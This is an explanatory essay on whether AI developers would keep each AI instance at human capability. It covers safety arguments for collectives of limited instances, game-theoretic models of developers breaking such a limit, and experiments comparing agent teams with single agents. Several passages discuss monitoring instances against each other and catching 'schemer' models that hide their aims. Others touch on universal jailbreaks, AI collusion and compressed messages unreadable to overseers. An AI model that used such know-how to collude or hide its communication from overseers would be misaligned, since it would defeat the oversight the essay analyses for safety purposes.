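# Would AI developers keep each AI instance at human level? Competition, verification and enforcement of a per-instance capability ceiling

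## What a per-instance ceiling is and why it has been proposed

A per-instance ceiling is a rule that limits how capable each copy of an AI model can be, but not how many copies can work together. To offer customers more capability, a company could put ten thousand copies of a model that outperforms no human expert to work on the same project, but it could not train a model that outperforms every expert and sell access to that. The idea comes from writers on AI safety, several of whom have argued that a large group of limited systems would be easier to supervise than one system of the same total power. They mostly don't address whether companies with rivals and demanding customers would accept such a rule.

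An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and its own working context (the text and data it is working from). A trained model is a large file of numbers, so a company can run as many instances as its hardware can support. Two instances of the same model differ only in what they have read and done since they started. A collective is many instances that divide work and exchange results, assessed as one system. A per-instance ceiling limits how capable each instance may be, but not how many instances may run.

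The usual name for such a collective, "collective superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Collective superintelligence*, reports that Bostrom defined it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, over many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises the two other forms he described. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed. A per-instance ceiling rules out quality superintelligence in any single instance but permits collective superintelligence. A collective is not interchangeable with a quality superintelligence, because it does best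 on work that people can split into parts and finish in parallel, and splitting the work adds communication overhead.

### The safety case for many limited instances

*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a forum post by a European AI Office employee writing in a personal capacity, makes the fullest argument from a collective of human-level instances. IABIED is short for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The post proposes a counterexample. Suppose someone made software copies of the minds of a few clever friends who work well together, and ran billions of these copies at 100 times human speed. The group would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war, although no copy would be cleverer than the friend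 it came from. If the friends were decent people, the group would probably not kill everyone. The writer expects much the same result if the copied minds are replaced with AI models of about the same ability and temperament.

That replacement works only if developers can find out what each model is like, which the limit on ability makes easier. An instance as clever as the writer's friends could not take over the world alone, or even get past a major company's security. Developers can therefore study it, give it test tasks that last months, catch it when it goes wrong and retrain it, and survive their own mistakes. Reviewers also have a fair chance of judging its work, because it is no better at the job than they are. The writer also doubts that developers would fail to notice a human-level "schemer", safety researchers' term for a model that hides its real aims and resists its training.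 The argument depends heavily on this claim, but he offers no experiment to support it.

As a further check, several other instances review the same action from different angles, and the writer expects some of them to notice when one instance breaks a commitment. He would switch off every instance after twenty years of its own running time (about 73 days at 100 times human speed) and keep most of the population under one year old, so that a newer instance, still close to the version the developers tested, watches each older one. He concedes that one bad input might corrupt every copy at once, as happens with a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safety training wherever the model runs. He proposes that each instance run slightly different filters on what it reads.

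*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) gives a more even comparison between a group of generally intelligent AIs and a single AI that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group. Members of the group would have to share information in a standard language, which people might be able to read, while the modules inside a single system may develop private codes. Developers could also limit the bandwidth between members to make their messages easier to follow, though a commenter on the post pointed out that this would encourage compression, and well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone without the key. A group whose members want different things may pursue any one goal less single-mindedly. But competition among members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, and a group is awkward to retrain because it is hard to tell which member was responsible for a joint result.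 Ngo does not decide which is safer, and thinks the danger depends mainly on how developers train the individual members.

Checks between systems are also central to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes "comprehensive AI services", a large set of task-focused systems, some of which build other systems, that together do everything people expect from one general AI. Developers can test a component by itself, without the doubt that arises when the same function is part of an agent that has its own goals and may have a reason to deceive. They can also have some systems propose answers and others look for flaws in them. In response to the worry that the systems would conspire, Drexler argues that collusion is harder when there are many actors with different histories and objectives, when they make one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot observe, and when a single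 defector can make the plot fail.

Ten thousand copies of one model are numerous but not diverse. Drexler's reasoning therefore supports a mixed collective much more strongly than a cloned one, and it supports the mutual surveillance in the IABIED post less than it first appears to. Drexler also does not cap his services at human level. He gives the example of a translation system that might be superintelligent at its task, with a huge store of knowledge about the world, and remain safe because it only turns one text into another.

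The main doubt about these arguments concerns groups of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a "patchwork AGI", in which agents that each fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) reach it together. Its example is a financial report. One agent hands out the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to find the trends, and the first then writes the summary. None of them could have produced the analysis alone. Dividing the work gets round the limits of a single agent, such as a short working context, narrow training or missing tools. A patchwork AGI could emerge suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks, and people might not recognise it straight away. Under a per-instance ceiling, every agent would still pass its individual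 test while the system as a whole went well beyond what the test was meant to prevent.

The IABIED post's writer does not really dispute this. In replies to comments, he calls committing to the collective plan "deeply irresponsible" because the chance of disaster would be worryingly high, and he defends only the claim that the chance is below 90%. He also expects developers to ignore the plan, because running billions of human-level copies is probably not the most efficient route to superintelligence. He thinks people will go on to build faster, smarter and more unified minds, which are probably also more dangerous. He describes a more practical, temporary version, in which a responsible group with a lead over its competitors would hold at human level, use its AIs to work out how to make stronger ones reliably do what people intend, and then resume the race. The group could hold at human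 level only while it kept its lead.

Drexler is more hopeful about incentives. He argues that customers want services and that the practical reasons to build a single self-modifying general agent are "surprisingly weak". But he also expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see it done. Neither he nor Ngo asks for a binding limit at human level, and the IABIED post is a thought experiment. Readers have to piece together the ceiling as a rule for companies from these arguments, and much of its detail is still open.

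### Which humans, and at what

A "human level" ceiling has to specify which humans it refers to. The lowest plausible standard is the typical adult. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task humans can routinely do, so a ceiling just short of that would leave an instance unable to do some ordinary things people do. A more generous standard is a qualified professional, which would let an instance draft a contract or review a scan about as well as the person a customer now pays. The most generous is the best expert alive. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, so a ceiling that excluded only superintelligence in their sense could sit at the very top of the human range or a little above it. The clever friends in the IABIED post fall somewhere between the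 professional and the best expert. A ceiling at the best expert would leave most human work open to each instance, while one at the typical adult would rule out much paid work, so the choice is worth a great deal of money to a company.

A rule must also specify whether the ceiling applies to each field separately or to overall ability. A field-by-field ceiling would allow an instance to match the leading expert in every field, which no human has ever done. A ceiling on average ability would allow an instance to be far beyond human level at designing pathogens, as long as it was poor at enough other things. The uneven skills of present models make the choice harder. Tomašev and colleagues note that the same model can reason at doctoral level on hard problems and make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Because models already beat experts at some tasks, a strict field-by-field ceiling would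 require developers to remove skills that they now sell.

### What a rule could limit

No single measure captures an AI's ability, so a rule has to limit something that developers can count or control. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to count, and a developer knows it before the model exists. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed legal limits on computation. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same computation, so ability can rise under a fixed limit.

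Prediction error is closer to what a model has learned. Language models train by predicting the next piece of text, and log-perplexity is their average error at this, so a cap on ability would set a minimum error. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for evolving limits on AI relative to people and favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for thresholds. The score alone does not show which people a model matches, however, so a company would have to relate it to human performance with another test. Task length is already in human units, because a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A rule might allow tasks of a day and forbid tasks of a month. Such a rule would directly limit the long, unsupervised projects that worry safety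 researchers, and also the projects for which customers might pay most.

Other limits apply while the model runs:

- **Running speed.** The IABIED collective runs at 100 times human speed, so its designer evidently does not count speed as ability. The reading-group post gives a reason to count it: someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one.
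- **Thinking time.** This is the computation an instance may spend on a single problem. The same trained model often gives better answers when it has more.
- **Memory.** Drexler suggests restarting a system from a saved state, so that it carries nothing over from the last job, and metering the knowledge it receives. The twenty-year switch-off in the IABIED post is a loose limit of the same sort.

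Whoever runs a model can change these settings in an afternoon, without further training. A developer that kept to a human-level ceiling only by limiting its model's speed, running time or memory would already have a model that could exceed the ceiling, and its rivals would know that.

Any such rule must also define where one instance ends. Some products already run several copies of a model on a question and return one answer, so the customer sees a single system. The commenter on Ngo's post doubted that the boundary between one AI and many is real in such cases, and the IABIED post agrees that it is blurry. A company under pressure could call almost any strong system a collective. The definition used here, one running copy with its own context and task, is workable for today's models but would be harder to apply to a design in which copies shared memory continuously.

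### How a ceiling differs from other kinds of restraint

A pause stops work only for a time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. After such a delay, the company may build the strongest model it can. A ceiling has no end date, but it lets work continue below the limit, so a developer can still make its models cheaper and run more of them.

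Under a release restriction, a developer builds the stronger model but withholds it from the public or sells it to a few approved customers. The developer can usually still use it in-house, including to build the next model. A ceiling would deny the developer the model too, so a developer would give up more by promising to keep to one, and outsiders would find that promise harder to check.

A cap on the number of copies is nearly the reverse of a per-instance ceiling, because it limits the collective and lets each instance be as capable as its developer can make it. Someone who takes patchwork AGI seriously might want both limits. But a ceiling is tolerable for a company mainly because the company can run more instances to make up for each one being less capable, and a cap on copies would remove that option.

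Before agreeing to a ceiling, a company would want to know how much capability and revenue it would lose, which depends on how far running more instances can make up for each one being less capable. It would also want to know whether anyone could detect a rival exceeding the limit, since the rival might never release its strongest model, and who could make the rival stop.

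## Theory: when rivals would abandon a ceiling and when they would keep it

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the safer way to build or run AI. The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Yudkowsky and says the computer scientist Paul Christiano popularised the term. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists an August 2019 talk by Christiano as the earliest recorded use. In the talk, he credited Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that reliably tries to do what he wants and one that is simply more competent.

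Yudkowsky's 2017 page *aligning adds time* compares two AI projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but keeps a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned AI, and the other cuts every corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. As evidence, he cited NASA, which wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, and rockets, where most of the cost goes on making sure they do not explode.

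The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises Christiano's distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. People can get the tax paid by persuading individual developers to bear it or by helping a group of them to bear it together. Researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Reducing the tax is the more attractive route for most safety measures, because developers need little persuading to adopt a measure if they give up almost nothing by doing so.

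Whether a developer can bear the tax also depends on what it is competing on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could build the system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A human-level ceiling should do well on training, since a developer that stops there skips the most expensive training runs, but performance is harder. One proposal in the overview aims at the equivalent of a huge tree of people who consult one another, which is close to a capped collective. Hubinger thinks it could compete as long as a person can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. It would fail if the hardest tasks need flashes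 of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and date, and counts Bostrom's collective intelligence towards performance. A developer running enough capped instances might therefore match a stronger rival's work and still lose the customer, because each copy costs money to run. How much cost matters depends on the contest. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI agents gradually take over the world economy, and the cheapest good design spreads furthest. In another, powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, and having the most capable AI advisers matters much more than having cheap ones. Such a faction could afford thousands of capped advisers, and would want to exceed the ceiling only if no number of them could match one stronger adviser.

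### Why research cannot remove the whole tax

Research has removed the alignment tax on some safety measures, and in one case reversed it. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, discusses InstructGPT in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. People who compared answers then preferred, on average, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

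A ceiling is different because it limits performance on purpose. InstructGPT lost ability as a side effect, so engineers could look for ways to restore it. Any technique that restored the lost ability to a capped instance would break the rule. Researchers could still make the collective better at dividing work, passing on results and catching mistakes, which would reduce the tax.

Leike proposes measuring a safer model's performance tax as the extra computation it needs at run time to match a less safe model. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure suits a ceiling because a capped developer makes up for lost performance by running extra copies. If it takes ten capped instances to match one uncapped instance, and each uses as much computation as the uncapped one, the tax is 900%. If no number of capped instances can match it, the tax is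 infinite.

The tax also grows over time, because a capped instance stays at the same level while uncapped rivals improve. Most other safety measures apply to whatever model a developer has built, so the safe product improves along with the technology. If an uncapped instance does the work of two capped ones today and that ratio doubles every year, it will do the work of sixteen after three years. Cheaper computing doesn't close the gap, since the rival's computing gets cheaper too.

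In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano judges that society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but probably could not handle a tenfold one. He calculates that at a tenfold gap, resources invested in unsafe systems would increase their share of influence by 30 to 1,000 times per decade, so even a few defectors would soon matter. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers very easily. The two views are compatible, because Leike has in mind a market with no common standard, while Christiano is counting on researchers, and perhaps regulators, to favour safe systems. If today's models are close to human level at the work customers pay for, a ceiling might start with a gap near 10%, but the gap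 would grow as unrestricted models improved.

Leike makes an exception for AI that does alignment research inside a company, where it doesn't compete for customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises its cost to only 11%. A developer could therefore use capped instances for its own safety research long after it could no longer sell them against stronger rivals. But the tax would compound if the safety work also made each new generation less capable.

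### A game between two developers

Two developers, A and B, sell to the same customers. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep a human-level ceiling or exceed it. The payoffs are invented for illustration and represent everything a developer cares about, including its own safety.

| | B keeps the ceiling | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ceiling** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 16 |
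| **A exceeds it** | A gets 16, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B keeps the ceiling, A gets 16 by exceeding it and 10 by keeping it. If B exceeds it, A gets 6 by exceeding it too and 2 by keeping it. Exceeding is better for A in both cases, and B's position is identical, so both exceed and get 6 each, although each would have got 10 if both had kept the ceiling. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a developer that sincerely prefers the shared ceiling does better by exceeding it.

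Developers may keep the ceiling if exceeding it brings a loss that falls only on the developer that exceeds it. Without that loss, a developer gains 6 by exceeding the ceiling when its rival keeps it (16 minus 10) and 4 when its rival also exceeds it (6 minus 2). If the expected loss is above 6, keeping the ceiling is better whatever the rival does. If it is below 4, both still exceed the ceiling. Between 4 and 6, one developer exceeds the ceiling and the other does better by keeping it. A penalty of that size could therefore give the whole advantage to the more reckless company.

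A company pays a fine only if inspectors catch its breach, so the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. A fine of 20 outweighs the temptation of 6 only when that chance is above 30%, and a fine of 60 only when it is above 10%. A fine of 5 would not be enough even if inspectors caught every breach. The required chance also rises as uncapped models improve. If the payoff from being the only company to exceed the ceiling rose from 16 to 26, the temptation would rise from 6 to 16, and a fine of 20 would work only if the chance of detection were above 80%.

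### Playing the game every month

Rivals meet repeatedly, so a developer that breaks the ceiling can expect the other to respond. Suppose the two play every month, and each keeps the ceiling until it discovers that the other has broken it, after which both exceed it permanently. If a breach stays hidden for k months, the developer that breaks the ceiling gets 16 a month for those k months and 6 a month afterwards. Each developer gets 10 a month if both keep the ceiling.

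The comparison depends on how much developers care about the future. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. With d at 0.95, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9.5 now. A steady payoff of x a month for ever is worth x/(1−d), so:

- Keeping the ceiling is worth 10/(1−d).
- Breaking it is worth [16(1−d^k) + 6d^k]/(1−d).

A developer does at least as well by keeping the ceiling if 10 is at least 16 − 10d^k, which means that d^k must be at least (16−10)/(16−6), or 0.6. At d = 0.95, d^9 is 0.63 and d^10 is just under 0.6, so the ceiling holds if breaches come to light within nine months but not if they take ten. It would hold for up to 50 months if developers were more patient, at d = 0.99, but for only four at d = 0.90.

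A discount factor of 0.95 a month implies great impatience by ordinary business standards, since it makes a payoff a year away worth only 54% as much as one today. But the factor also includes the chance that the game will end. If developers think there is a 5% chance each month that someone will permanently win the market, even a perfectly patient company should use 0.95. Believing that a decisive breakthrough is imminent therefore makes the ceiling harder to sustain, even if the belief is wrong.

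Repetition makes the ceiling possible but does not guarantee it. It is also stable for both developers to exceed the ceiling every month, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. The threat to retaliate must also be credible. A capped developer that has lost its best researchers, or never bought the computers for larger training runs, can't retaliate by racing, so each developer has to stay ready to exceed the limit it promises to keep. False accusations can also end the arrangement. If inspectors wrongly accuse someone in 2% of months, it will last about four years on average, even if both developers comply.

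OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already contains a milder version of this conditional promise. It allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast script (2026).

### What breaks the model

The formula assumes that once a rival discovers the breach, it catches up and both get 6. But the rival may not be able to catch up. 80,000 Hours imagines OpenAI pausing for a month when a competitor's AI can do all the work of AI research. The competitor could run thousands of copies around the clock and make several months' progress in that month, and the gap would keep growing. In the game, a lasting lead raises the payoff after discovery for the developer that broke the ceiling. If that payoff is 8 instead of 6, rivals must discover a breach within five months for the ceiling to hold. If it is 10, no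 speed of detection is enough, because even after discovery the developer receives at least as much as it would have by keeping the ceiling. This problem is especially relevant to a human-level ceiling, since a collective of capped instances might itself automate much of AI research and so shorten the time that a secret breach needs.

The ceiling is more fragile the more developers there are. If each one independently has a 5% chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten. Retaliation also becomes less targeted, because a developer that responds by exceeding the ceiling harms all the others that kept to it.

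Outsiders are a problem even if every member is honest. Suppose a company in a country that never signed, or a group that publishes an open-weight model, takes enough customers to reduce the shared ceiling's payoff from 10 to 5. If the payoff from racing together is still 6, the members would now rather exceed the ceiling, and with good reason, because their restraint would no longer bring the benefit they had agreed to it for.

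Developers may also disagree about the risk, which gives them different payoffs. A company that thinks stronger instances are safe may see little value in a shared ceiling. If it values both keeping the ceiling at 5 and both exceeding it at 6, a threat to resume racing will not deter it, because it prefers racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer's "safety range" is the capability level it can handle safely, and restraint becomes necessary when its most capable system is about to pass that level. Two companies can agree on this principle and still disagree by years about when it applies. A fixed ceiling at human level avoids that argument, but the company that expected to handle more will think the limit is too low.

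### What published race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice. A team's score is its ability minus its safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams also feel some enmity towards each other. At the model's maximum, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

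They found that the danger usually rises with the number of teams and, less intuitively, with what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the most a team can gain by skimping on safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
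| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger here because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing faces only an average chance of losing. There are exceptions. When teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger slightly, because only weak teams take large risks and they are less likely to win a crowded race. When enmity is low, making every team's ability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

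This result differs from that of the monthly game, in which a ceiling survives only if rivals learn about breaches quickly, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model move once and have no agreement. News about a rival can therefore only frighten them. To keep a ceiling, companies need to know whether their rivals are complying, and inspectors could tell them yes or no without publishing each company's test scores.

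The model also implies a risk of ceilings that their supporters rarely discuss. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. A ceiling stops the leaders from advancing while others catch up. If it collapsed, the race would restart from a near tie, and under the formula the leading team would take almost no precautions. A ceiling that lasted three years and then failed could therefore leave the world worse off than if nobody had adopted one, unless developers had used those years to learn how to make stronger models safe.

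Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield have treated the same pressure as a cooperation problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses their work to describe how every company ends up investing less in safety than it would like, while their relative positions stay much the same. That is the bottom right corner of the payoff table, where both developers exceed the ceiling and neither gets ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who show that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

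Newer models differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not. If a catastrophe would hit every player equally, the same term appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice.

The two-developer game shows when this reasoning applies. Suppose a breach by either developer causes an accident that harms everyone and lowers both developers' payoffs by 8. If B keeps the ceiling, A now gets 10 by keeping it and 8 by exceeding it, so A keeps it. If B exceeds the ceiling, A suffers the damage either way, and gets −2 by exceeding it too and −6 by keeping it. Each developer will therefore keep the ceiling if it trusts the other to, and abandon it otherwise. If a second breach did a further 8 of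 damage to both, A would keep the ceiling even when B did not. So it matters whether the danger comes mainly from the first superhuman instance or increases with each company that builds one. Someone who believes that a single uncontrolled system could take over the world has less reason to keep the ceiling once a rival has exceeded it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or public preparedness, rises at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes this analysis to Fudenberg and Koh and reports that low risk can sustain perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and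 hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This is more encouraging than the cancellation argument, partly because the firms can respond to each other's speed instead of deciding once whether to wait or deploy. But because the threshold keeps rising, a firm can stay below it and still make progress. A ceiling fixed at human level would not move, so the firms would have a growing reason to abandon it as safety research advanced.

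### When restraint pays for itself

The argument so far assumes that a developer would itself gain by exceeding the ceiling, which may not be true. Drexler's view that the practical reasons to build a single general agent are weak implies that the 16 in the table is too high. If a developer that exceeded the ceiling alone gained less than 10, because customers were happy with teams of capped instances and the extra training was expensive, there would be no dilemma.

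Fear of accidents can also give a developer a selfish reason to keep a ceiling, since an uncontrollable model would reach the developer's own staff, computers and secrets first. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a repeated race in which a company advances 1 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it does not. Unsafe development brings a higher payoff in every round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk of a setback, which only the winner faces. A company that expects to win therefore has a reason to be careful, while one that is far behind can gamble without expecting to face the setback. Under a ceiling, the firms chasing the leaders would likewise have the most to gain from a breach and less to lose from an accident.

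*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the argument to countries. In its model, a country that wins the race safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. It sets the safety level at 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that joins a moratorium. Suppose, as a simplification, that racing guarantees victory but brings a 15% chance of disaster, which is worth 0. Racing is then worth 0.85. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2, which is more than 0.85 when W is below 0.3. Restraint is therefore in a country's own interest if losing is not too bad. A country that thinks the loser will be at the winner's mercy would set W close to 1 and race.

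Liability works in the same direction, but a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth 50 had a 5% chance of causing 1,000 in damage by exceeding the ceiling, the expected harm would be 50, but the company's expected loss would be only 2.5, well below the 6 needed to change its decision. Lawsuits are better at discouraging frequent, moderate accidents that a company would survive.

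The motives of reputation and hiring depend less on a company's wealth. Christiano expects researchers and engineers to be happier working on projects they see as good for people, which would slightly hinder reckless developers and improve the best safe systems. A company known for keeping its promises might also win government contracts more easily. Developers have accepted some delays for safety, including OpenAI's pause of its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026. Christiano expects such informal pressure to make up for small efficiency gaps but is unsure about large ones. These motives would therefore help a ceiling most in its first years, before uncapped models have pulled far ahead.

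## Experiments: what many limited instances give up against one stronger model

Nobody has directly measured how well a group of capped instances can match one stronger instance. But since 2025 researchers have published many comparisons between groups of AI agents and single agents. An agent is an instance that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Most of these comparisons use the same model on both sides, so they show what extra copies add at a given level of ability. A few compare many copies of a weaker model with a stronger one, which is much closer to the choice a capped developer would face.

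### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest use of extra copies is to give them all the same task and keep any correct answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and checking an answer takes little work. Then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
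| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

To match a stronger model that solves the task nine times out of ten, a developer needs 11 attempts if each has a 20% chance of success, and 230 if each has a 1% chance. If every attempt uses as much computation as the stronger model, the alignment tax is 1,000% in the first case and 22,900% in the second.

The formula suits tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as writing a proof that software can verify or a program that has to pass tests. Without such a check, someone has to choose among the answers and may choose badly. A vote among the copies helps only if they give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. So adding copies doesn't help with a judgement that none of them can make, such as which of several research plans is the most promising.

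Many limited instances are also poorly suited to long chains of dependent steps. An instance that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only 8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 55%. If the copies can check every step before moving on, though, three attempts per step raise the chance of success to 99% with less work. The disadvantage therefore depends largely on whether a project allows reliable checks along the way. These can be hard to get in software, where a bad early design decision may cause no visible trouble for months.

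Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same problems, so their attempts are not fully independent. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If it had had the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, the two runs together would have solved about 11.

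Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar flattening on a larger scale in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave each of 12 tasks, ranging from writing fast code for graphics chips to formalising mathematics, to about 100 separate agents, usually for 12 hours, and kept the best result. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. The first 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that all 100 achieved.

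Simple statistics explain why. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A weaker model would therefore need about 100 attempts to reach a stronger model's average if its own average were 2.5 standard deviations lower, and about two million if it were five lower. Real agents did worse than this on nine of the 12 tasks, where no single agent reached the score the bell curve predicted for the best of 100.

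### One agent or several copies of it

Copies can also divide a task or share what they learn. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. Each model worked alone or in one of four kinds of team: copies that had no contact and whose outputs were combined at the end, copies under a manager, copies that debated, and copies that had both a manager and direct contact with each other. Solo agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

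| Work | Teams' scores relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis at an entry-level analyst's standard | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Common office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line work, such as system administration | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Resolving reported issues in real software | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

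In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of rounds before it had looked widely enough, while a team ran the searches in parallel. In Minecraft, an agent working alone could build a wall in three turns. A managed team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

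This last pattern is mildly encouraging for a capped developer, since copies help most on work that is hard for a single copy. But it is only a tendency. The statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in scores, and two of the six kinds of work were tested on only 20 problems per configuration. The teams' coordination overhead also ranged from 58% for copies with no contact to 515% for the mixed design, so equal rounds did not mean equal compute.

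Anthropic reported a larger gain from a product it sells. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a research project and starts several subagents to search at the same time. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and its smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. Asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. Willison (2025), a software developer who had doubted that such designs were worth the trouble, wrote that the account had changed his mind.

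The team used far more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers generally pay by the token. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The company also says that most coding work has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. Anthropic has not published its internal test. The team's lead agent was also as strong as the single agent that the team beat, so the result does not show what a team with no strong member could do.

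Researchers who give a single agent and a team the same amount of computation usually find smaller gains from the team, or none. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models on questions that require linking several facts, with the same cap on total thinking tokens for a single agent as for a whole team. With 1,000 thinking tokens per question, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, against 38.8% for debate, the best of five team designs. At 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.0%.

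Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason. Agents write their messages from the material they have read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. That is true, but the argument assumes a reader that misses nothing, and real models lose track of long or confusing texts. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the source text with random tokens, a team of agents working in stages clearly beat the single agent.

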